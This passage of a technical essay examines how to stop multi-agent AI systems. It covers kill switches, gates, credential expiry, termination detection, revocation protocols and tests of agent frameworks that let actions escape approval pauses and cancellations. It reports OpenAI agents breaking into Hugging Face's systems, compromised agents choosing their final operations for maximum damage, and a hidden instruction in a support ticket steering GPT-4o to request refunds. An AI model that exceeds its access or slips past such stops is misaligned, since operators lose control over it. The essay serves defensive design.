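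A limit on the number of operations doesn't limit the harm each one does. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could choose its last 50 operations to cause the most damage. Smaller budgets reduce this risk but require more frequent renewals. Renewals affect 2% of operations with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of 10.

### Cutting off the model

A gate or an expired credential leaves the agents running, so they can still plan, use computing power and propose effects. Cutting their access to the language model addresses this directly, because an agent without a model can't decide on anything new.

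The security company CrowdStrike released a switch of this kind on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected *gateway*, a program that carries the agent's traffic to the models. The company is still developing controls for employees' computers, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers, and plans to let customers terminate agents on their computers soon, but has given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as a way to control model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. Subin (2026) reported for CNBC, in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, that a person has to decide when to cut an agent off and when to restore its access.

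In the invoice system, this switch would stop O, R and W from making new decisions if all their model traffic went through the gateway. The queue would still pay the first order, because it doesn't use a model. W's program might also carry out a payment that the model had requested just before the cutoff. An agent that could switch to a model on its own computer wouldn't need the gateway. CrowdStrike says its own gateway covers traffic to "supported AI models and services".

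Salesforce sells a switch that cuts credentials instead. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. For the invoice system, this would be more useful than cutting model access if the switch blocked the queue's credential.

Someone has to activate each of these switches. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then changed its emergency procedures. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be acting dangerously. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.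 Its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Pausing by default is sensible, since the agents stop even if the team doesn't reach a decision. But 30 minutes is long compared with the other delays. An agent performing 100 operations a second could complete 180,000 in that time. If a 40-second credential limit followed a 30-minute decision, the limit would account for only about 2% of the total delay, so faster decisions would help much more than faster heartbeats.

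### Is complete mediation any easier to guarantee?

Critics can reply that this approach replaces one problem with a similar one. Nobody could show that every agent in a chain would stop, and showing that every effect passes through the gate also means proving a claim about the whole system. Khan accepts that the gate's guarantees depend on this condition, and Zhu and Wang's proofs assume it too. If a developer forgets to wrap one payment tool, that tool can still make payments after a stop, and the gate won't detect them.

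Still, this claim is easier to establish than the one it replaces, because an operating system can enforce much of it. On Linux, an administrator can allow an agent's tools to connect only to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the bank. Khan reran the tests of the five Python frameworks under such a restriction, and all of them passed. A confined tool can't reach the bank even after a release, so a trusted program outside has to carry out the payment.

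Network rules don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, or from passing data to another process on the same machine. Khan tried three such routes. All of them worked until Khan added further restrictions, enforced by the Linux kernel, which blocked all three. The company still has to trust the kernel, the gate and whoever configures them.

The restriction also covers subagents created later, as long as they start inside it. This is an advantage over the inheritance view, which depends on every new agent having the right disposition. But the restriction works only on machines that the company controls. A supplier's agent may act through the supplier's own accounts, which the company's gate can't affect.

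### When the gate or the network fails

A single gate is also a single point of failure. Khan therefore requires tools to treat no response from the gate as a refusal, so a broken gate delays payments but lets none through. In one test, Khan killed the gate abruptly and restarted it, and it still refused effects that it had already released or whose run had been cancelled. In another, Khan ran three copies of the gate and killed the leading one. A second copy took over within 1.9 seconds and had a record of the earlier release. The formal verification doesn't cover the software that coordinates the copies.

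Stolen credentials are harder to handle than failures. Someone who stole the secret that authenticates approvals could approve any held payment, and someone with a parent's heartbeat key could keep its orphans active until the services received a replacement key over the network. Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in secure hardware but excludes physical attacks on that hardware from the analysis.

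Credentials that lapse by default can halt healthy agents even without an attack. A service stops receiving heartbeats both when the operator stops the parent and when a cable fails, and it can't distinguish the two. With Deochake's recommended settings, a 40-second network fault freezes a healthy group of agents, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. The hardware system also produced a false stop when 16 agents started at once. They interfered with one another's access to the device, and all of them halted although the device was genuine.

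Random heartbeat losses do little harm because services refuse an agent's requests only after it misses several heartbeats in a row. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate requests, and sending heartbeats by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. But the simulation treats each loss as independent, whereas an outage stops all heartbeats at once.

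The protections against outages also give orphans more time. A grace period of three intervals extends the limit from 40 to 70 seconds. Giving subagents three future heartbeats in advance has about the same effect, unless the operator can reach the services to replace the parent's key. No setting avoids this trade-off, because any rule that lets healthy agents keep working through a minute without heartbeats also lets orphans act for that minute. A company could set a different limit for each kind of action, such as a short one for payments and a long one for reading a database.

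### When a sudden cut does harm

An outside control usually has no information about what an agent is in the middle of doing, so it may cut W off halfway through a transfer. Khan gives the example of a payment service that authorises an amount and then captures it. If the gate allows the authorisation but blocks the capture, the authorisation remains in force. SoundGate doesn't undo anything, and because it blocks every further effect of a cancelled run, it would also block W's attempt to put the money back.

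The operator can prepare for this by giving the reversing steps a separate run, limited to a list drawn up in advance. It also helps to ask the agents to stop before cutting them off. Deochake's system includes a special heartbeat that tells subagents to shut down in an orderly way, and the ordinary lapse takes effect whether or not they receive it. An operator could likewise send O, R and W a normal stop signal, give them 20 seconds to finish or reverse any transfer, and then cancel the run at the gate. If the agents are shutdownable and the signal reaches them, the gate will have nothing left to interrupt after 20 seconds. Shutdownable agents are therefore still useful behind a gate, even though the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

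## Whether a system has stopped while its work is still in transit

An operator who has ordered a stop also needs to know when it has taken effect, and the four views suggest different tests. If shutdownability is inherited, the operator can check that every agent has halted. Under contracts, the operator can wait for the last deadline to pass. If a gate enforces the stop, the operator only needs to check that the exits are closed, even if agents are still running. But the first two tests are unreliable while work is in transit between components, and the third helps only if the list of exits is complete.

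*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* illustrates the basic failure with two services, P and Q:

1. P reports that its outbox is empty.
2. P sends Q a message.
3. Q reports that its inbox is empty.
4. The message reaches Q.

Both reports are true, but an operator who reads them together could wrongly conclude that no work is left. If P is R and Q is W, the message is a finding about an invoice, and W can pay the invoice after the operator has read both reports.

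Questioning R and W at the same instant wouldn't help, because the finding could be in the network rather than in either mailbox. Separate machines also have no exact shared clock to define "the same instant". Even on one machine, two events can be too close together to order reliably. When something arrives in the same millisecond as a stop, one of Joshi's tests counts it as arriving after the stop. Waiting works if there is a known limit on how long a message can be in transit, but a queue that retries failed deliveries may have no such limit.

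### Counting what each agent still owes

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, consider a job that starts at one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks to one another. They add a second kind of traffic to the job's own messages. For every message a machine receives, it must at some point return a *signal* to the sender. Each machine keeps two numbers:

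- *C* is the number of messages it has received but not yet answered with a signal.
- *D* is the number of messages it has sent that have not yet brought back a signal.

A machine may send a signal if C > 1, or if C = 1 and D = 0, so it can send its last signal only when it is not waiting for any signals. A machine that still has messages to send must keep C above zero. A machine with C = 0 and D = 0 must not send anything until it receives a message.

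In the invoice system, the operator starts the job. Leaving out the queue, and counting once the messages have arrived, a run could look like this:

| Step | O (C, D) | R (C, D) | W (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator gives O the July invoices | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| O sends R a research task and W its instructions | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| R sends W two findings | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| W handles both findings and sends R two signals | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
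| R sends O a signal | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| W sends O a signal | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| O sends the operator a signal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This method detects the finding that the two mailbox reports missed. R's D includes the finding while it is in transit, even though W's count doesn't. R therefore has to withhold its last signal, so O has to withhold its own, and the operator keeps waiting.

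When agents can send work in circles, each machine must also send its last signal to whichever machine first brought it into the job. Without this rule, O could give R a task, R could send W a finding, and W could send R a question. R would then have C = 2 and could signal O first. O would tell the operator that the job was over while R and W were still working. Under the rule, R has to signal W first, and it can't signal O until W has signaled R.

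Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the operator gets the final signal within a bounded number of steps after the job has ended, and never before. The proof works for any pattern of connections. Misra and Chandy's *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes* adapts the scheme to CSP, where it can also detect deadlock.

The scheme only detects the end of a job, so the agents still have to obey the stop. W could obey by discarding its findings and returning signals for them without placing any orders. Sending one signal per message adds little overhead compared with a model call. It is harder to ensure that every component takes part, including the queue and any supplier's agent. If a component crashes before it returns its signals, the operator waits forever, though this is better than wrongly concluding that the system has stopped.

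The ban on starting work unprompted also matters. A timer that begins a payment run every Monday violates it, as does a supervisor that replaces silent workers. With the timer, the final signal could arrive on Friday and payments could resume on Monday.

### Taking a snapshot and halting in it

Another approach is to record the state of the whole system and inspect the record. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, show how this can go wrong when two processes pass a single token back and forth. If someone records the sender while it holds the token, and the channel after the token has entered it, the record contains two tokens. If someone records the channel before the token enters it, and the sender after it has sent the token, the record contains none. In the invoice system, a payment order could be missing from the record in the same way.

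Their solution uses a *marker*, a special message that has no effect on the work itself:

1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends markers in the same way.
3. For each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its own state and before that channel's marker.

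If R sends a finding before its marker, the finding appears in the record, either in the channel or as something W has received. If R sends it after the marker, the record shows that R still has work to do. In both cases, the system doesn't look finished. But this works only if the record covers more than mailboxes, because R can be about to send something while its outbox is empty.

The recorded state may never have existed at any one moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it on the way from its state when the recording began to its state when the recording ended. That is enough to detect *stable* properties, which remain true once they become true. If the record shows that all work has ended, it has ended by the time the recording is complete. If the record shows unfinished work, the operator learns only that work was unfinished when the recording began,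 and has to make another recording.

The proof requires channels that lose no messages and deliver them in order. If R's marker arrived before a finding R had sent earlier, W could record the channel as empty while the finding was still in transit.

Miller and Choi (1988), in *Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs*, turn the snapshot into a way to halt processes. A process that receives a halt marker forwards it on every outgoing channel and then halts, instead of recording its state and continuing. They prove that the processes halt in exactly the state a snapshot would have recorded, with undelivered messages still in the channels. As in the contract for a line of agents, each process must forward the stop before it halts.

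This basic version fails if messages flow in only one direction. In a pipeline from R to W to the queue, a halt that begins at the queue never reaches R. A process that rarely receives messages from the others may also halt long after they do. Miller and Choi solve both problems with a controller that never halts and has a channel to and from every process. Its messages interrupt whatever a process is doing.

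The method is meant for debugging, where it helps to keep undelivered messages so that the program can continue later. This is a hazard in a shutdown, because if R's second finding is still in the channel when W halts, a replacement for W could read it and place the order. Orders that W sent before its marker also reach the queue before the marker, so the queue may pay them before it halts. A shutdown therefore also needs a rule that cancels any messages left in the channels.

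### Why two agents can't be sure of stopping together

None of these methods makes agents halt at the same moment, though a company may sometimes want that. If W and V split transfers, as in the earlier two-account example, V must not keep paying after W halts. The company might ask for a guarantee that neither worker ever halts without the other.

Nobody can give a useful guarantee of this kind if the link between W and V is unreliable. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why with the older puzzle of the *coordinated attack*. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B therefore sends a confirmation, but won't attack without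 knowing that it arrived. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no number of confirmations is enough.

The proof carries over directly to W and V:

1. Take a protocol that guarantees that neither worker halts alone, and a run in which both halt after *k* delivered messages.
2. Whoever sent the last message halts without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Because neither ever halts alone, the other worker must halt even if that message is lost.
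4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* − 1 messages would have been enough.
5. Repeating the argument reduces the number to zero. But if no message arrives, neither worker has heard about the stop, so neither halts.

So neither worker ever halts under any protocol with this guarantee. Halpern and Moses prove that the same is true of any protocol that drops simultaneity and guarantees only that if one worker halts, the other eventually will.

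The reason is that acting together requires *common knowledge*. Both workers must know about the stop, both must know that both know, and so on without end, but each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. Even if every message arrives, small variations in delivery time prevent the workers from coordinating to act at exactly the same time, because neither can tell exactly when the other received the message.

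Weaker kinds of coordinated stop are possible, depending on the links:

| What the company can rely on | What the stop can achieve |
|---|---|
| Every message arrives, and delays differ by at most ε | All agents halt within ε of one another |
| Every message arrives, but with no time limit | All agents eventually halt |
| Each message arrives with a known probability | All agents halt with high probability |
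| Every message arrives by a known time, and the agents share a clock | All agents halt at an agreed time |

If signals take between 2 and 2.5 seconds to arrive, for example, agents that halt on receipt will halt within half a second of one another. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, sending three copies reduces an agent's chance of missing the stop to one in a million.

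The puzzle is a limited obstacle to shutdown, since most agents can safely halt alone. R can halt whether or not W has, and the operator can keep resending the signal to W until W confirms. The proof also assumes that agents carry on if they receive no message, but agents with expiring credentials can't do so for long. If V receives a renewal that W misses, though, V can still act alone for a while.

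The operator can still find out that everything has stopped, because that doesn't require common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe this as a change from knowledge scattered across a group to knowledge that one member has.

### Retiring one source of authority

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, which appeared in September 2026, Zhu and Wang call a system *quiescent* with respect to an authority that the operator has withdrawn if that authority can no longer cause a new effect and the system has accounted for everything that got through beforehand. A system may not be quiescent even when all its agents are idle, because a scheduled job may still be able to trigger a payment. A quiescent system may also have processes still running, for example if W is busy with work that a different department ordered.

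They call each source of authority a *root*. In the invoice system, a root might be the finance department's permission to pay July's invoices. Their protocol retires a root in five stages:

1. **Cut.** A central ledger marks the permission as retired. In the same step, it freezes a list of all the services the work could reach and a list of all handoffs made so far under that permission. After this, nobody can create or extend authority under it.
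2. **Fences.** Each place that accepts effects, such as a payment gateway, learns of the cut and enters a fence in its own log. It refuses every request under the retired permission that comes after the fence. Requests that it accepted earlier, and that are still relevant, each get a receipt.
3. **Handoffs.** Each handoff from one service to another has a unique token. The sender records it once, and the receiving side records exactly one outcome. It either accepts the handoff into a named piece of work, refuses it at a fence or lets it expire.
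4. **Reports.** Each service signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its tokens.
5. **Verdict.** A separate program checks the reports against one another.

The fence blocks payments. The cut alone doesn't, because W may already have all the permission it needs and the ledger doesn't control the payment gateway. The fence also avoids the need to compare clocks. If the gateway's log has W's first payment as entry 41, the fence as entry 42 and W's second request as entry 43, the gateway gives the first payment a receipt and refuses the second, whatever time the ledger's clock showed at the cut.

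The tokens deal with the failure of P and Q. The system counts as quiescent only if

tokens sent = tokens frozen at the cut = tokens with a recorded outcome.

The equation compares lists of individual tokens, not totals, so a lost finding and a duplicated one can't cancel out. If R sent a finding and W has no record of it, the lists differ even if both mailboxes are empty. Tokens matter most when a service accepts work now and carries it out later without rechecking the original permission, as the payment queue might.

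The three possible verdicts are:

- **Quiescent.** Every service has reported, every fence is in place, all remaining work is closed or has other valid authority, and the token lists match.
- **Not quiescent.** The reports reveal a specific problem, such as an open task or a payment accepted after a fence.
- **Indeterminate.** The reports reveal no such problem, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

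A known problem takes precedence over missing evidence. The checker never converts a timeout into "quiescent", however long the operator has waited.

### What the reports can prove together

Zhu and Wang's Theorem 1 shows that the reports compose. If the checker returns "quiescent", no payment under the retired permission has escaped the accounts or got past a fence, and none ever will. The proof goes through the ways a payment could escape:

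- The gateway refuses any request that comes after its fence.
- A payment from before the fence has a receipt, and nobody can extend it into a further payment.
- A finding in transit has a token and therefore an outcome. If W accepted it, W's report must cover the resulting task.
- Nobody can create new authority under the retired permission, because of the cut.

Since fences are permanent, the same reasoning applies at all later times.

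The theorem depends on nine assumptions, including that the frozen list of services is complete, that no effect can bypass the fences, and that the ledger has a record of every handoff under the permission at the moment of the cut. The last assumption seems to mean that R has to register each finding with the ledger before sending it to W, which makes the ledger a bottleneck that Dijkstra and Scholten's signals avoid. A company with a single exit could do without most of this and refuse the effects of a cancelled run, as Khan's SoundGate does.

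"Quiescent" is also weaker than "no effect after the stop". If the gateway takes two seconds to install its fence, W can still pay an invoice in those two seconds. The payment gets a receipt, and the protocol doesn't reverse it.

One of the two limits set by Theorem 2 is that P and Q fail in their general form. Truthful reports from every service that it is locally quiescent don't guarantee that the whole system is quiescent unless the tokens also match.

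The other limit is that a checker can't tell whether an *opaque* service, which neither lists its remaining work nor installs a fence, has finished. One supplier's agent may have nothing left to do, while another that looks the same from outside has a payment scheduled for tomorrow. The checker has the same evidence about both, so a verdict of "quiescent" could be wrong. The only sound verdict for such a service is "indeterminate", even when the agent is idle.

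A fence at the company's own gateway would still block the scheduled payment, unless the supplier's agent pays from its own account. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol eventually reaches "quiescent" if, among other conditions, every service eventually reports and every handoff eventually has an outcome. A supplier that never answers can therefore keep the protocol from ever reaching "quiescent". The protocol guarantees that it never gives a false all-clear (safety), but it can't by itself guarantee that an all-clear will ever come (liveness).

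### Seventeen small tests

Zhu and Wang tested a program in which a worker already has an effect scheduled when the stop arrives. The worker acknowledges the cancellation and then submits the effect anyway. This is a realistic sequence, since common agent protocols treat cancellation only as a request. The results were:

| What the operator did | Tests | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
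| Made the cut but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Did the same, then reloaded the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Did the same while another process had an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

The other ten tests covered cases such as an opaque service, a handoff in transit and an attempt to reopen a closed one. In one test, the program accepted an effect before the cut and another between the cut and the fence. It still reached "quiescent", because both effects had receipts. All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records they had altered to be invalid.

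The tests are small and synthetic. Only one covers the cut without a fence. The "effects" were harmless records on the same machine, and no test used a network or a real payment service. The main result also follows from the design, since the cut doesn't touch the place that accepts effects. The tests therefore show that the program follows its specification in 17 chosen cases, but not how often the protocol would fail in a real company.

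### Agents that work for two departments

In the examples so far, all of W's work has come from O. Suppose the purchasing department has its own orchestrator, B, which also sends W invoices. If finance stops O and everything below it, W halts and purchasing's invoices go unpaid, even though purchasing wanted them paid. If W keeps running, it may also keep doing finance's work.

The right response depends on how the departments' authority combines. For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang record every minimal set of roots that is enough to authorise it:

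- With **alternative authority**, the sets are {finance} and {purchasing}. Either department can authorise the payment.
- With **joint authority**, the only set is {finance, purchasing}. The payment needs both.

If authority is joint, a stop from either department ends the work. If it is alternative, so that either department's authority is enough, the work may continue under purchasing's authority, but only after an explicit switch. In a single step, the system checks purchasing's current permission and substitutes it for finance's, for the same operation and with no wider effects. Without that switch, the payment still counts as finance's, even if purchasing could have authorised it. Two of the 17 tests covered these rules, and the program allowed an effect after a valid switch and refused one that needed both roots of authority but presented only one.

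Liu, Yu and Jiang, in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a delegation, for alternative authority only. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted root. If G is the graph of all delegations and X is the set of withdrawn ones, the agents that lose their authority are

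T(X) = reach(G) − reach(G without X),

where "reach" means all agents that have such a path.

If W has created a helper, H, and finance withdraws only O's delegation to W, both W and H still have a path through B. So T(X) is empty, and neither should stop. A rule that stops everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop both.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in the agent framework LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received work from more than one parent. They then simulated withdrawing delegations. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another parent, the stop-everything-below rule removed the agent, while VERA kept it. A rule that follows delegations only within one organisation stopped too few agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation.

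These perfect scores follow from the definitions, because the researchers measured each rule against T(X) itself. They also designed the workflows, so the tests don't show how common shared agents are in practice.

### Withdrawing several delegations at once

If finance and purchasing both withdraw their delegations to W, no path to W remains, and W and H should both stop. But each withdrawal on its own leaves the other path intact:

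T({O→W}) = ∅ and T({B→W}) = ∅, but T({O→W, B→W}) = {W, H}.

Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combines the results would handle each one correctly but get the pair wrong, because it would stop nobody.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in 200 random graphs of 80 agents. Combining the separate results for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and never more than five. They chose delegations leading into shared agents, where this failure is most likely, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The same failure occurred for 8 of 33 pairs of alternative parents in graphs taken from published LangGraph applications.

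To fix this, the software can remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before working out which agents are still reachable. It can also handle them one at a time if it updates the graph after each. Errors can still occur if two operators or services act on the same outdated copy of the graph, which is most likely in an emergency, when several people may be withdrawing delegations at once.

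Joint authority and rules such as "any two of three departments" need a different formula. Under the two-of-three rule, one withdrawal leaves W authorised and a second stops it. VERA determines only which agents may still act, and it accounts only for withdrawals that have reached the checking service. It doesn't find an order that W has already placed in the queue, so a company would still need fences and an account of the handoffs.

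But if finance orders the stop because W is paying fraudulent invoices, purchasing's authority does not justify letting W continue. Liu and colleagues accept that cutting off an agent entirely suits some cases, such as a stolen key. A stop order should therefore specify whether it withdraws one department's authority or halts W for everyone. The company must also decide in advance who may give the broader order, because it halts work that other departments have authorised.

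## Whether present agent software meets the conditions

Even a precise stop order works only if the software running the agents carries it out. Most developers use a *framework* for this, a ready-made library that runs the agents' steps, calls their tools, and has functions to pause, cancel or time out a run. If a stop has to reach a tool or another company's agent, it must also pass through a shared protocol. Tests and specifications from 2026 show large gaps in both the frameworks and the protocols.

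### Four ways for an action to escape a stop

Khan tested six open-source frameworks without using a language model. Each test is a small workflow of ordinary functions, and an "action" is a line that a function adds to a log. Any failure must therefore come from the framework, not from a model's choices. Khan fixed the criterion for failure before running each test, so every result is a yes or no.

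In the invoice system, the four failures would look like this:

- **During an approval pause.** In one step, W starts two branches. One asks a manager to approve the day's payments, and the other makes a payment. The framework pauses only the first branch, so the payment goes out while the manager is still deciding, and a rejection comes too late.
- **Twice on resume.** W places a payment order and then, in the same step, asks for approval to e-mail a receipt. When the manager approves, the framework runs the step again from the beginning, and W places the order a second time.
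- **After a cancellation.** W's payment tool is busy when the operator cancels the run. The framework reports the run as cancelled, but the tool carries on and pays a second later.
- **After a timeout.** O allows ten seconds for a payment. After ten seconds the framework reports a timeout, and after twelve the tool pays. By then, O may have ordered the payment again.

The table shows which failures occurred in each framework. Khan got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

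| Framework and version | During a pause | Twice on resume | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval gate | – | Yes | Timeout reported late |
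| LangGraph for JavaScript 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action let another branch act during the pause. The other branch's action finishes in the same step as the approval request, before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the manager's answer, so a faster answer wouldn't prevent it. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause.

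The two versions of LangGraph repeat actions when resumed because they restart the interrupted step from the beginning. The three frameworks that passed keep a record of finished work. Microsoft's and OpenAI's store the results in the data they resume from, and LlamaIndex restores its progress from a saved state.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. Python can interrupt a *coroutine*, a function that gives up control whenever it waits for something. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's all cleanly cancelled tools written as coroutines, but failed to cancel tools that blocked a separate thread, which Python can't interrupt in this way. In JavaScript, even the equivalent of a coroutine kept running after cancellation. An operator who presses "cancel" can't see these differences.

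When a timeout occurs, OpenAI's framework stops coroutines cleanly. If a developer tries to put a timeout on a tool that can't be stopped, the framework refuses to set the tool up, so the developer learns about the problem before the tool handles any invoices. CrewAI avoids acting after it reports a timeout, but only because it waits past the deadline and reports the timeout once the action has taken effect. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and their failures are partly due to this missing feature.

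LlamaIndex passed the timeout test, but the test was minimal, and a larger program could still fail to stop. One LlamaIndex user has publicly reported a workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

### How often the approval pause fails

A small test written to expose a fault can give a misleading idea of when the fault occurs. Khan therefore also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, with three to eight steps each. Every workflow had one approval request and between one and three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, running all the steps that are ready and then moving on to the next round. The outcome depended entirely on where an action stood relative to the approval request:

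| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same round, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
| Later round, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| After the request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

A pause in LangGraph takes effect at the end of the current round, so a designer can hold back a payment by placing it directly after its approval request on the same branch.

In a real agent, the model's choices affect which actions run side by side. It may request a payment and a harmless lookup in the same turn, and the framework may then run both at once. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o combined a consequential action with a lookup in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Khan then took three tasks that tended to produce such combinations and ran four models on them in LangGraph, with 300 runs each. An action went out during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

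| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |

Every combined request led to a failure, but the test workflow always put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches, the arrangement that failed 577 times out of 577. If the two had been on the same branch, LangGraph would presumably have held the action. The 215 failures therefore show how often these models make combined requests on tasks chosen to produce them, not how often deployed agents ignore an approval pause.

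On more natural tasks, GPT-4o and Claude tended to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks by other researchers. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o combined two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 turns that included any.

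Relying on this habit would be risky. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that call for two actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks contain at least two consequential actions. An attacker can also bring about the dangerous combination. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are no longer the newest models, and the rates for current ones could be higher or lower, but the frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

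Public bug reports give some independent support. Khan found 13 reports across LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex that directly describe a failed pause, resume or cancellation. None describes the software taking an action while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. That failure may be rare in practice, or the people affected may not have noticed it.

### Would a sturdier engine solve this?

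Some companies run long business processes on Temporal, an engine that saves the result of each finished action so that a process can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on it. Temporal clearly solved one of the problems, because after a forced restart it used the saved result instead of repeating the action.

The other three failures remained. One branch acted while another waited for approval. An action that ran past its time limit still took effect. Cancellation worked only for actions that regularly reported their progress to Temporal, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in reply to those reports. An action that sent reports stopped in time, but an otherwise identical one that sent none took effect after the caller had seen the run as cancelled.

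Temporal's documentation describes the cancellation and timeout behaviour, and nothing in it implies that a wait on one branch pauses the others. A company that moves its agents to Temporal gets protection against repeated payments, and can make cancellation work if every tool sends progress reports. It still has to add its own barrier to pause the other branches while one waits for approval.

### What a cancellation promises between programs

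A framework controls only its own program, so when O calls an outside tool or hands an invoice to a supplier's agent, a stop command has to travel over a protocol.

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's July 2026 rules (*Cancellation*, 2026), a tool server that receives a cancellation *should* stop the work, but it *may* ignore the message if it can't cancel the request. A payment service that can't cancel a payment can therefore go ahead with it and still comply with the protocol. The server also shouldn't respond to a cancelled request, so O can't tell from the lack of a response whether the server has stopped.

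Over an ordinary web connection, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation. This errs on the safe side, since a broken cable also cancels the request. But it means a supervisor cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault, the same confusion that led to the unwanted replacement W′.

Even a server that follows every recommendation may depend on the tool to stop itself. The Model Context Protocol's official Ruby library doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, according to its guide *Cancellation*, so long-running tools have to check for cancellation themselves. If a tool never checks, it runs to the end, and the library only withholds the response.

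For long jobs, a server can return a task number that the client uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol (2026) moved this feature out of the protocol's core and into an optional extension in July. A server must acknowledge a request to cancel such a task, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be listed as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The client is allowed to delete its record of the task as soon as it requests cancellation, and may then have no way to find out what happened.

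A2A, the protocol for exchanging work between agents, is slightly more informative. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that an agent that receives a cancellation request attempts to cancel the task, without guaranteeing success, and returns the task's updated state. O can then at least see whether the task counts as cancelled. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* adds that, if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates about the task. The task may still have effects after the updates stop, since a payment already in a queue can go through without an update or a warning.

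To cancel a task, a client needs its ID. Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, warns that by default the basic call for sending work doesn't return until the task has finished or needs input. The specification's general description says the call returns immediately, so developers should check their own software. If the call returns only when the work is over, an orchestrator can't cancel in time unless it follows the task's updates live or finds the task in the agent's list. Some frameworks don't offer cancellation for remote agents at all. Agno is one example, according to its *Cancel Agent Task*.

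The most important gap for a chain is that neither protocol's cancellation rules require an agent to cancel work it has passed on. Suppose O cancels an invoice job at a supplier's agent, which has already passed it on to a third agent. The supplier's agent can stop its own work and correctly report the task as cancelled while the third agent still pays the invoice.

O can't easily solve this by contacting the third agent directly. A2A treats a remote agent as opaque, as Ghumare explains, so a client sees a description of the agent and the states of its own task, but none of the agent's tools or plans. The supplier's agent could still cancel everything it has delegated, and report "cancelled" only when those tasks have ended, without revealing who does the work. The protocol would need a rule requiring this and a way to report a partly complete cancellation.

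### Subagents that outlive their supervisor

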